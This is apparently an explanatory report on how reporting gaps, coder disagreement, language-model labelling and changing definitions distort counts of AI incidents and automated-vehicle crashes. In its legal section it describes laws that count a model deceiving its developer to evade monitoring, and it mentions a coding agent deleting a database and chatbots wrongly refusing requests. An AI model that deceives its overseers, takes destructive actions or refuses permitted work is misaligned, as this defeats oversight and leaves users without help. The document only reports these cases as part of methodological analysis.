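The two failure types' chances of passing any single stage differ by at most a factor of three, but a wrong answer is 43 times as likely as a harmful refusal to enter the database. If these probabilities stay the same after the filter changes, they cancel when each type's count after the change is divided by its count before. But the database would still record very few refusals. If harmful refusals rose from 10,000 to 14,000, the recorded count would rise from about 10 to 14, which could easily happen by chance.

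Slow harms are likely to drop out at the first two stages. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that subtle persuasion or dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. All of its incidents reached the databases through third parties such as journalists, litigants and regulators, so none includes a child's own account.

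Many other incidents drop out later. Mengesha and colleagues write that the EU AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but that nobody has to collect these reports in one place or publish them. *From Incidents to Insights* notes that only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media reach AIID.

A deployment factor can change the chance that an incident passes a stage. If the pharmacy has an employee check the chatbot's answers, the employee will notice mistakes that customers would have missed. Suppose the check halves the true rate of harmful wrong answers but triples the chance that one enters the records. The count will rise by 50%, and the check will look harmful. Comparing wrong answers with refusals would avoid this problem only if the check also tripled the chance that a refusal enters the records.

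### Bounds for missing reports

A count of recorded incidents gives a minimum for the true number, but a few entries can change that minimum sharply. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many cases in AIID's entries involved chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The estimate rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and nearly all of the increase came from two entries about large groups of users or chatbot characters. Minimums for two periods also cannot establish a trend, since the true figures could be higher by different amounts.

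Srivastava and Sah recommend a method from the economist Charles Manski that calculates the most extreme results the missing incidents could produce. In the example, type B accounts for 20 of the 60 recorded incidents without the factor (33%) and 80 of the 120 with it (67%). Suppose that 20% of all incidents are missing from each group and their types are unknown.

| | Recorded | Missing | B's share if all missing incidents are A | B's share if all missing incidents are B |
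|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factor | 60 | 15 | 20 of 75 (27%) | 35 of 75 (47%) |
| With the factor | 120 | 30 | 80 of 150 (53%) | 110 of 150 (73%) |

The lowest possible share with the factor, 53%, is higher than the highest possible share without it, 47%, so B's share rose whatever the missing incidents were. If more than 25% of incidents were missing, the ranges would overlap and B's share could have fallen.

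AI incident databases almost certainly miss far more than a quarter of incidents, so these bounds will seldom settle anything. They are wide because they allow for the possibility that every missing incident without the factor is of one type and every missing incident with it is of the other. An analyst can get a more useful result by assuming a limit on how unevenly reporting changed. If the reporting of B relative to A changed by no more than a factor of two in either direction, B's true rate grew by a factor of between two and eight relative to A's. Reporting could explain the whole difference only if the reporting of B had grown at least fourfold relative to that of A. Like the ratio itself, these limits describe the factor's relative effect on the two types and do not show whether it raised or lowered the rate of either.

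### Unmeasured differences between deployments

Complete reporting and a good exposure figure would still leave the possibility that something other than the factor caused the difference. The E-value, which Srivastava and Sah also recommend, measures how strong that other cause would have to be. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If a ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating the E-value. If exposure doubled in the example, then B's rate doubled and A's halved, so both have an E-value of 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4.

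Suppose deployments with the factor are more often in hospitals, where type B failures are common anyway. This alone could create an apparent doubling if hospitals were at least 3.4 times as common among deployments with the factor as among those without it, and type B failures were at least 3.4 times as common in hospitals as elsewhere. If one of these ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger. Ratios of a and b can produce an apparent ratio of at most ab ÷ (a + b − 1).

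A high E-value is not evidence that reporting was even. In the registry of AI agent incidents by Kumar and colleagues, records of fully autonomous agents were 6.8 times as likely to involve real harm as records with human approval. The E-value is about 13, a strength of association that would be very high for an ordinary unmeasured cause. But the fully autonomous records were also seven times as likely to come from actual attacks or failures rather than from disclosures and demonstrations. Across the whole registry, records of actual attacks and failures were about 50 times as likely to involve real harm as the others. Together, these two associations could produce a ratio of up to 6.25 even if autonomy had no effect on harm, so how these events became public could account for nearly all of the apparent danger of full autonomy.

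## Whether coders agree on the failure type

Analysts who compare failure types assume that each incident is labeled correctly. A coder, either a person or a language model, assigns the label from the available text, often a single news story. If two coders would label the same incidents differently, a change in the count of one type may come from the coding rather than the deployment factor.

### Measuring agreement

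Percentage agreement is the share of incidents to which two coders give the same label. It can be high even when the coders often disagree about the rarer type. Suppose two people sort 100 chatbot incidents into wrong answers and wrongful refusals. They agree on 85 wrong answers and five refusals, and each labels a different five of the remaining ten incidents as refusals. Their agreement is 90%, but only five of the ten refusals each coder found are the same.

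Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder labeled 90% of the incidents as wrong answers. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the incidents. They actually agreed on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

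When an incident can have several labels, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number of different labels either chose. Pittaras and McGregor give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". They label the causes as "distributional bias" and "limited training data". A second coder who chose "limited training data" and "lack of transparency" would share one label out of three, for an index of 0.33. The Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance agreement, so it can't be compared directly with kappa. Neither measures accuracy, since two coders who read the same misleading article may well agree on the wrong label.

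### People as coders

In the 2022 pilot of the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of AIID at the time. They gave each incident an average of 3.78 technical causes and marked 51% of all their labels as only "potential". That figure understates the doubt about causes, because it includes labels for each system's goal, which is nearly always known. If the experts marked every goal as known, about 61% of their other labels were only potential. Pittaras and McGregor do not report how often two experts chose the same causes.

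In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) measured how well coders agreed when using a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Three of the colleagues labelled five incidents, and their Jaccard index averaged 0.71 (range 0.65 to 0.78). Coders new to the taxonomy would probably agree less, because these three had helped to develop it and had already reworded its questions after a trial on 16 incidents. The three disagreed most about harm, a subject on which two of them had much less background than the third.

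Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, report higher agreement from inside a company. They sorted 156 serious failures of a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers into four root causes. Five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each, and a second round covered 31 of the 156. Agreement was about 90%, with a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). One cause accounted for about 60% of the incidents and another for about 20%, so chance agreement would be roughly 42%. At that level, a kappa of 0.89 corresponds to 29 matches out of 31.

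The engineers had advantages that coders of public incidents lack. They could read logs and internal post-mortems, and they had only four broad categories to choose from. If an incident had several causes, they were to pick the one that came first in the incident summary. This rule makes agreement easy, but it leaves the choice of category to whoever wrote the summary.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports a kappa of 1.00. An engineer at Meta received definitions of six classes of failure and descriptions of 20 incidents, and assigned every incident to the same class as Bajaj. This is weak evidence that coders agree almost perfectly, because two coders who agree on 86% of incidents in the long run would still match on all 20 about one time in 20. The engineer had also, as Bajaj discloses, written one of the papers discussed as related work, so the two may share ideas about failures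 that other coders would not.

The engineer considered four of the 20 incidents ambiguous. In two of them, a model had invented legal advice or citations. The mechanism belonged in one class and the legal consequences in another, and both coders classified by the consequences. The label they agreed on therefore describes the damage more than what went wrong. Anyone using these classes to study a change meant to reduce invented answers would have to look for some of those answers under safety and compliance.

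*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of incidents involving children, used a larger sample and found lower agreement. Two team members independently labelled the incidents, and the team measured their agreement on a random 150 of the 1,331 before settling the differences. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. Kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag that marked a plausible worst case where the harm was unconfirmed.

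The two trained coders had the most trouble distinguishing improper use from malicious use, and breaches of regulation from violations of contextual norms, such as a chatbot discussing adult topics with 13-year-olds. Norm violations make up 398 of the incidents and regulatory breaches 227, so nearly half of the collection falls into the second pair of categories. The team therefore treats every finding about failure modes as provisional.

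### Language models as coders

Researchers increasingly have language models label whole incident databases, because reading thousands of incidents by hand takes a long time. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes using Claude Sonnet to label AIID for the AI Incident Tracker. One request had the model summarise an incident and assign its type of risk. A second had it rate the severity of the harm from a structured list that left out the original articles' commentary, because that commentary had led to misclassifications. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Mylius advised readers to treat the trends as illustrative until a fuller check was done.

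Some checks test only whether a model is consistent. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), a model classified each incident three times, and the researchers kept the categories that came up at least twice. This reduces random errors. If each run were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But a model that applies the wrong definition of a category will probably do so on all three runs.

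Different models are less likely to share a misunderstanding. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which tests a well-known ranking of security risks, had three models vote on 6,639 incidents. Each model chose one of 20 categories or marked the incident as out of scope. The study records how far the models agreed, so a reader can exclude disputed incidents. Excluding them makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but can distort the counts. If refusals were harder for the models to recognise than wrong answers, a larger share of the refusals would be removed.

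Another approach is to have people correct a model's labels. *RiskNet* (2026) used a language model to draft labels for 2,285 incidents, had experts revise them, and then trained models on the revised labels to label the full dataset. Because the experts saw the model's suggestions first, they may have missed some of its errors, for the same reason that a pharmacist might approve a chatbot's bad draft. The trained models would then learn those errors.

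In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to classify 6,893 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM by how companies, courts and others responded to the incident. Two people labelled 300 of the entries without seeing the model's labels or each other's, so those labels could not influence their own.

| | Mean Jaccard index | Identical sets of labels | Pooled kappa |
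|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 0.68 | 27% | 0.76 |
| Model and person 1 | 0.78 | 48% | 0.84 |
| Model and person 2 | 0.83 | 55% | 0.88 |

In the study by Popchanovska and colleagues, the model agreed with each person more than the people agreed with each other. Bieringer and colleagues had found the reverse, with an agreement index of only about 0.55 between ChatGPT and their human coders. But their sample was tiny, their model was older, and their coders could write their own tags, whereas Popchanovska and colleagues gave the people and the model the same instructions and a fixed list of 32 responses. The later result is the better guide to current models, although it concerns responses and not failure types.

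It also covers only part of the process. The people and the model worked from short statements that GPT-5-mini had extracted from the articles, so they could not detect anything left out of them. In a separate check, a second model compared 375 of these statements with the articles and judged 87% faithful. The errors were concentrated in articles that were not in English.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) went further in replacing human coders. They compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors, and had Claude Opus 5.5 label all 9,001 incidents and support every label with a quotation. On 100 of the incidents, its kappa with a human coder was 0.92. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labelled a tenth of the incidents, and agreement between the two models was also high for most labels. But both models come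 from Anthropic and may make similar mistakes, so the comparison with the human coder is more informative.

Agreement can also be suspiciously high. Mengesha and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's labels with those of several people for incidents involving chatbots and automated vehicles. On the chatbot incidents, one person's overall agreement with the model had a kappa of exactly 1.0, which no other pair reached. The researchers suspect that this person may have seen the model's labels, and they do not rely on the result.

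### Labels that follow the company's account

A model can follow its instructions well and still repeat bias in the text it codes. Jang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 code companies' written descriptions of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS), then checked its answers against the companies' forms, which the model was not given.

| What the model had to determine | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the crash was on a public road | 99.6% |
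| How badly anyone was hurt | 97.9% |
| Whether an airbag deployed | 95.3% |
| Which vehicle struck the other | 86.7% |
| What the ADS vehicle was doing just before | 83.0% |
| Crash type | 74.4% |

The 86.7% for the striking vehicle hides how often the model missed crashes in which the ADS vehicle struck the other. The forms record 26 such crashes, and the model identified only seven of them, a recall of 27%. This lowered the share of crashes with the ADS vehicle as the striking vehicle from 10.7% to 4.1%. Because the true share is about 11%, a program that always answered "struck" would be right 89% of the time. Jang had told the model to go by the geometry of the contact and ignore fault, but its answers still tended to follow the company's description of the crash. Jang therefore used the forms to analyze rear-end crashes.

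The text can also omit a fact needed to classify the crash. Under Jang's rules, any crash in which an airbag deployed should count as reportable to the police. The forms record 112 such crashes, but the model labelled 20 of them as not reportable because the description never mentioned the airbag.

Jang also edited 50 descriptions to see what would change the model's judgement of whether a crash was reportable. Adding an injury or another valid reason raised the rating in at least 94% of cases. But irrelevant edits changed it in about 18%, and replacing the company's name changed it in 14%. A comparison between two companies could therefore partly reflect the model's response to their names.

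### Which categories coders agree on

Coders do best with facts that a report is likely to state outright, such as whether an airbag deployed. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, the two models agreed well on which organisation provided the AI system (kappa of 0.86 to 0.92 over three runs) but less reliably on who had deployed it (0.66 to 0.84). News stories usually name the maker of a chatbot, but a coder often has to work out who deployed it.

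Coders agree fairly well on the kind of harm. The same two models had a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 when they sorted incidents into the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Allmendinger and colleagues use as kinds of harm. Kappa fell to between 0.73 and 0.80 when the models decided whether the harm arose from the system's capabilities, its interaction with people or its wider effects on society. Where harm arose is closer to what went wrong, and agreement in the children's study was also lower for failure modes than for harm categories. The disagreements about harm among Bieringer and colleagues are evidence against this pattern, but they involve five incidents and coders with unequal training.

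Coders agree least on rare categories. In the study by Popchanovska and colleagues, kappa between the two coders was 0.76 overall but 0.17 for measures against conflicts of interest. A good overall kappa therefore does not show that coders agree on the category an analyst needs.

None of these studies asked coders to separate wrong answers from wrongful refusals. Coders should find this distinction easier than most, because it depends on what the chatbot wrote, not why it wrote it, and a news story may quote the words. Some cases would still be borderline. If a customer asks about a double dose and the chatbot replies only that they should ring a doctor, one coder may call that a refusal and another may call it good advice.

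### How errors change a comparison

Mislabelling can make opposite effects look smaller without changing their direction. At the first of the two intersections described earlier, the new layout reduced type A crashes from 60 to 45 and increased type B crashes from 40 to 55. Suppose coders mislabel 20% of each type as the other. They then record 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 type A crashes before the change and 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 55 = 47 after it. The 25% fall in type A looks like 16%, and the 37.5% rise in type B looks like 20%.

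The second row of the table applies the same error rate and true effects to a place where type A is rare. There, type A appears to have risen.

| | Type A, true | Type A, recorded | Type B, true | Type B, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of similar size, 20% error | 60 → 45 (−25%) | 56 → 47 (−16%) | 40 → 55 (+37.5%) | 44 → 53 (+20%) |
| Type A rare, 20% error | 20 → 15 (−25%) | 32 → 34 (+6%) | 80 → 110 (+37.5%) | 68 → 91 (+34%) |
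| Error for type A rises from 20% to 40% | 60 → 60 (0%) | 56 → 44 (−21%) | 40 → 40 (0%) | 44 → 56 (+27%) |

In the second row, 16 of the 32 crashes recorded as type A before the change are really type B, as are 22 of the 34 recorded afterwards. Mislabelled type B crashes rise by 6 while real type A crashes fall by 4, so both types appear to increase. AI incident databases are vulnerable to this problem because some failure types, such as wrongful refusals, are rarely reported to them.

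If the error rate is the same in both directions, an analyst who knows it can undo the damage:

true count = (recorded count − error rate × total) ÷ (1 − 2 × error rate)

For the first row this gives (56 − 20) ÷ 0.6 = 60 and (47 − 20) ÷ 0.6 = 45. In practice the error rate is estimated from a sample. If a check of 100 incidents found 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%, which would put the corrected fall in type A between 21% and 33%.

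The third row is more worrying, because nothing real has changed. Coders mislabel 20% of type A incidents in the first period and 40% in the second, and this alone produces what look like opposite effects. The error rate could rise if journalists described the incidents in the first period and the company described them in the second, or if the coders knew that the pharmacy had made its filter stricter and were therefore quicker to see refusals.

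Jang's figures show how large such an effect could be. In a hypothetical case, ADS vehicles and human-driven cars each have 100 rear-end crashes and are the striking vehicle in 50 of them. If police records identify all 50 for the human-driven cars but a model with 27% recall finds about 14 for the ADS vehicles, the ADS vehicles will appear to run into others 73% less often, even though the true rates are equal.

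An analyst can prevent some of this by mixing the incidents from both periods or groups, giving them all to the same coders, and hiding which group each came from. Hiding the group does not help when the texts differ. If a model coding the incidents makes more errors in languages other than English, as GPT-5-mini did when it extracted responses, a comparison between British and Brazilian deployments will be biased even if the analyst mixes the incidents.

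### Several causes for one incident

Incidents with more than one cause would be hard to classify even if coders always agreed. At a school near Baltimore in 2025, an AI weapons detection system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives each incident one primary failure mode and classifies this one as a reliability failure. Nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded, but the study records this only as a contributing failure, which it leaves out of the counts. A researcher who wanted to know whether human review prevents such incidents would find this one counted only as a system error.

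Counting every cause does not solve the problem. The 41 incidents in the GMF pilot average 3.78 causes each, so they produce about 155 cause labels, and each new incident adds nearly four on average. The counts are also no longer independent, because removing one cause can prevent an incident that had two, which lowers both counts.

Suppose a company's AI agent leaks private data 40 times in a year. Ten leaks happen only because the software does not filter hidden instructions out of web pages. Another ten happen only because the agent has too much access to email. The other 20 require both causes. The company then restricts the agent's email access, which prevents every leak except the ten caused by the missing filter alone.

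| How the coder treats leaks with both causes | Missing filter, before → after | Too much access, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Counts both causes | 30 → 10 | 30 → 0 |
| Counts only the missing filter | 30 → 10 | 10 → 0 |
| Counts only the access | 10 → 10 | 30 → 0 |

The company did nothing about the filter, yet under the first two rules, leaks attributed to the missing filter fall by two thirds. Under the third rule, they do not change. Two coders who had agreed on any one of these rules would have a kappa or Jaccard index of 1. To see what the restriction did, an analyst would have to count leaks with only the first cause, only the second, and both as three separate groups. That is manageable with two causes, but ten possible causes can combine in 1,023 ways, far more than the number of incidents that AIID records in a year.

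## How changing definitions alter the counts

Even when coders agree on every label, a trend can be misleading if the categories, or the events companies must report, change from one year to the next. Both have already changed in the records that researchers use.

### Two versions of one taxonomy

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has written two versions of its harm taxonomy for the AI Incident Database (AIID). The AIID describes the older version on its *CSETv0* page and publishes charts for the newer one.

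| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Five levels of severity, from negligible to critical | A four-part test that an incident passes or fails |
| Human involvement | High, medium or low autonomy | Levels 1 to 3, where 1 is the most autonomous |
| Unequal harm | Any basis on which the harm was uneven | Different treatment based on a protected characteristic |
| Government | One sector, "public administration and defence" | Public administration, defence and law enforcement as separate sectors |
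| Cause within the system | Specification, robustness or assurance | Not among the published charts |
| Intent | Accident, deliberate or unclear | Not among the published charts |

For counting failure types, the most serious loss is the field for causes. Coders had used it to mark systems that did something their designers did not really want (specification, 45 incidents), failed because of their surroundings or inputs (robustness, 35), or could not be adequately monitored or controlled (assurance, 16). The newer charts do not continue these counts.

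In the autonomy fields, the older "high" roughly matches the newer level 1 and "low" matches level 3, but "medium" does not match level 2. Medium only requires that a person oversees the resulting action, whereas level 2 requires someone who watches the system and can override it in real time. A bank whose staff check automated loan decisions the next morning would probably count as medium in the older version and as level 1, fully autonomous, in the newer one. A researcher who joined the two series could wrongly conclude that banks had stopped using human review.

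Splitting the government sector has a similar effect. The older version has 12 of 100 incidents under public administration and defence. The newer one has 13 of the 214 incidents that coders had labelled by 2024 (6%) under public administration alone, so government's share seems to have halved. Adding defence (2 incidents) and law enforcement (16) brings the share to as much as 14%, or somewhat less if some incidents have more than one of these labels.

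Few incidents have labels of either kind. In 2024 the newer CSET version covered at most 29% of AIID incidents, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy 25%, and the older CSET version 13%. The database has more than doubled since then.

### Categories tied to a technology

Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on methods or technologies and designed before the transformer would now put most incidents under "other". The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the type of neural network behind today's language models.

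In the older CSET labels, the most common tags for what a system did were decision support, autonomous driving, recommendation engine, facial recognition and image recognition. In the AI Incident Tracker, the most common purpose is now generating deepfake videos. The CSET coders could add new tags freely, but if they had been limited to those five, they would have had to label deepfakes, invented legal citations and a coding agent that deleted a database as "other". The total for "other" could then stay the same while one of these became rarer and another more common.

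Adding categories solves the problem for new incidents but makes the new counts hard to compare with earlier ones. If "AI agent" becomes a category in 2025, its count rises from zero that year even if agents had been causing incidents since 2023. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. Categories based on what happened should last longer. A rear-end crash is the same event whether a person or a computer was driving, and a wrong answer about a drug can come from a search engine or a chatbot. However, these categories are less useful to an engineer, who needs to know which technology failed.

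### Two versions of the Tracker

On an older page of the MIT AI Risk Repository's Tracker, 35% of incidents are in the EU AI Act's "high risk" class and 3% are in the "unacceptable" class, which the law prohibits. On the current page, the figures are 26% and 5%.

The older page also attributes 426 incidents, or 35% of the total, to malicious actors, which implies about 1,200 incidents in all. The current page gives no total, but AIID's numbering suggests about 1,700. If so, around 440 incidents are now in the high-risk class, and that number could have come about in at least three ways.

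| | High risk among the first 1,200 | High risk among the next 500 | High risk among all 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels stayed the same | 420 (35%) | 22 (4%) | 442 (26%) |
| Some old labels changed | 372 (31%) | 70 (14%) | 442 (26%) |
| New labelling, same mix of incidents | 312 (26%) | 130 (26%) | 442 (26%) |

In the first row, the new incidents are very different from the old ones, which is possible because AIID has added many deepfakes and scams. In the third row, the new incidents are the same as the old ones and the whole fall comes from the labelling, which is also possible because the Tracker has repeatedly revised the language-model pipeline that assigns the labels.

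Some relabelling of old incidents seems likely, though the evidence is weak. If no old labels had changed, about 10% of the new incidents would have to be in the "unacceptable" (prohibited) class and only 4% in the high-risk class, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The team could settle the question by running the current pipeline on only the first 1,200 incidents and publishing the result next to the old figures.

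### What different laws count

Laws and databases also differ in which events they count as incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's definition includes any injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It creates no duty to report. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers similar harms but requires most of them to be serious, and disruption of infrastructure to be both serious and irreversible. Neither definition includes near misses.

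California's SB 53 applies only to developers of the most capable models, who must report "critical safety incidents". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by access to or theft of its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

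The table applies these definitions to four invented events.

| Event | AIID | OECD incident | EU serious incident | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong answer makes a customer mildly ill | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot's wrong answer leads to a death | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the law covers the system | No |
| A driverless car runs a red light and just misses a pedestrian | Yes | No, a hazard | No | No |
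| A leading model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | Perhaps | No, a hazard | No | Yes, if catastrophic risk rises enough |

An analyst who moved from OECD records to Californian ones would find almost no wrong answers and would start to see deception, even if AI systems behaved no differently. Changing the definition within one database could also change the count substantially. Of the 100 incidents in the older CSET data, 41 involved actual harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. If AIID stopped counting near misses, between 41 and 85 of these incidents would remain, depending on how many of the unclear ones were near misses.

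The definition in New York's RAISE Act changed substantially before anyone filed a report under it. An earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The amended version adopts California's definition, so it includes deception that has not yet harmed anyone. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it applies from 2027.

That leaves SB 53 in force in December 2026 and RAISE still to come. It is less clear when incident reporting starts in the EU. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for systems embedded in other products to August 2028. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules when legislators reached their provisional deal. But according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has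 been published*, a summary of the final law by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new dates apply to chapter III, sections 1 to 3, and the article on reporting serious incidents is in a different chapter.

The difference may not matter much in practice, because the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and a duty to report incidents with those systems can hardly work without such rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, outside the postponed chapter, to report incidents to the EU's AI Office.

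Counts can also change when reports go to a different body. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that, under amendments to the Act, some serious-incident reports will go to the AI Office. A national authority that counted only the reports it received could then record fewer incidents even if just as many occurred.

### The 2025 change to crash reporting

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has amended its Standing General Order three times since June 2021. The latest version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Before that date, companies had to report every automated driving system (ADS) crash involving any property damage (Waymo, 2025).

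Companies must still report a crash if someone goes to hospital or dies, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They must now report other crashes only if the damage exceeds $1,000, or if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. The counts therefore no longer include minor crashes in which another car hits the ADS vehicle from behind, though they still include those in which the ADS vehicle hits the car ahead.

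Suppose that over some period other vehicles hit a robotaxi fleet from behind 100 times, and the fleet's cars run into the vehicle ahead 20 times. In 80% of each type, the damage is below $1,000 and no other reason to report applies. (The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety judged about the same share of rear-end incidents too minor to count.)

| | Old rule | New rule, same mileage | New rule, twice the mileage |
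|---|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind, actual | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Hit from behind, reported | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead, actual | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead, reported | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Suppose the fleet doubles its mileage and both types of crash happen exactly as often per mile as before. Reported crashes in which the fleet's vehicles are hit from behind fall by 60%, while those in which they run into others double, as if a software change had opposite effects on the two types. Dividing by mileage does not correct this, because the vehicles would still appear to be hit from behind 80% less often per mile and to run into others at the same rate. Comparing the two types with each other fails as well, because the rule changed the reporting of only one of them.

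Waymo calls the new requirement "asymmetric" and has stopped comparing its crashes of every severity with those of human drivers, since no human benchmark has the same asymmetry. It expects no effect on its figures for crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. Restricting a trend to those outcomes is probably the simplest way to protect it from the change. That leaves fewer crashes to analyze, especially of types that rarely injure anyone, such as backing into a parked car.

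A tow is a less reliable criterion because companies also tow robotaxis with little damage, as Jang found. Under the new rule, a minor bump from behind stays in the data only if the company tows the car. If a company programmed its cars to drive home with a broken sensor, it would report fewer of these crashes even if just as many happened.

The amendment also makes it harder to interpret the fall in the crash rate that Mengesha and colleagues calculated from the order's reports, from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The new rule applied for 199 days of 2025. If crashes were spread evenly over that year, the rule would have had to remove 77% of the crashes in those 199 days from the count to explain the whole fall. The lower estimate of mileage gives a 2025 rate of 7.5, and removing 38% would explain that smaller fall. The improvement may well be real, but an analyst would need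 to know how many reports the rule removed to say how large it was.

Other changes affect how researchers can use each report. The new form doesn't ask whether the police are investigating, and it combines two questions about airbags into one. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, now counts ADS crashes by the type of system engaged before the crash, whereas earlier charts used a field for whether the vehicle had an ADS. The agency publishes the reports from before and after 16 June 2025 in separate files, so the break is easy to see.

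In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asks to continue the amended scheme for three more years. The agency expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year. Roughly half (2,810) would require a report within five days because they meet criteria such as a hospital visit or a tow. These criteria do not depend on who struck whom. If the scheme stays the same, trends that start after June 2025 will use one rule throughout.

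### What counts as one incident

A count also depends on what each record represents. Mengesha and colleagues searched for self-harm cases involving chatbots, and 12 AIID records for 2025 matched. Six concerned individuals, three concerned safety tests that prompted harmful replies, and three were general accounts, such as a warning from a psychologists' association.

| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
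|---|---|---|---|
| AIID records | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| AIID records about individuals | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Harms estimated from the AIID records | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 5,000–55,000 |
| Entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | × 10 |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

The growth in entries differs between the two databases, but the growth in individual cases is similar, although the numbers are tiny. The language model's estimate of harms is almost useless for measuring a trend because two records about large groups dominate it. If journalists had written the articles behind those two records a year earlier, the same method would have shown a very large fall.

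Changing what counts as one incident can completely hide opposite effects. Suppose that, in the pharmacy example, an editor records each wrong answer separately, because the drugs differ, but files all of a year's refusals as one incident, because the same filter caused them. In the database, wrong answers would fall from 30 to 12 and refusals would stay at one, although refusals actually rose from 10 to 28. AIID's editors avoid clutter by filing repeated failures as "variants", but an analyst has to count the variants too.

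Crash data have the same problem on a smaller scale. Jang's collection contained 3,031 reports of crashes on public roads with the ADS engaged, but these described only 2,668 separate incidents, because several companies sometimes reported the same one. The amended order normally requires only one company to report each crash, so a count of reports would have fallen in 2025 for that reason alone. One crash can also involve two vehicles from the same fleet. In Waymo's data, a crash involving two of its cars, one of them parked, appears as two rows under a single report number.

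### Coding the same records twice

Statisticians who count deaths have a remedy for changed categories. When the United States adopted the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999, they took deaths from 1996 that already had codes under the ninth revision and coded them again under the tenth. For each cause, they then calculated a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = count under the new scheme ÷ count under the old scheme

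The records are the same, so any difference comes from the coding. For influenza and pneumonia, the ratio of deaths counted under the new codes to deaths counted under the old ones was about 0.70, so a 30% fall in recorded deaths from that cause when the new codes came in would have meant no real change.

AIID's charts for the newer CSET taxonomy give the two counts needed for such a ratio. One includes every incident that CSET's coders labelled, and the other includes only those that meet CSET's stricter definition of AI harm.

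| Sector | All AIID incidents | CSET definition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 0.88 |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 0.75 |
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 0.72 |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 0.40 |

Suppose AIID recorded 30 incidents in education and 30 in law enforcement one year, then adopted CSET's definition and recorded 18 and 21 the next. The raw counts fell by 40% in education and 30% in law enforcement. To estimate what the new definition would have produced in the first year, we can multiply each sector's count by its ratio of CSET to AIID incidents, which gives 12 for education and about 26 for law enforcement. On that basis, incidents rose by 50% in education and fell by about 20% in law enforcement.

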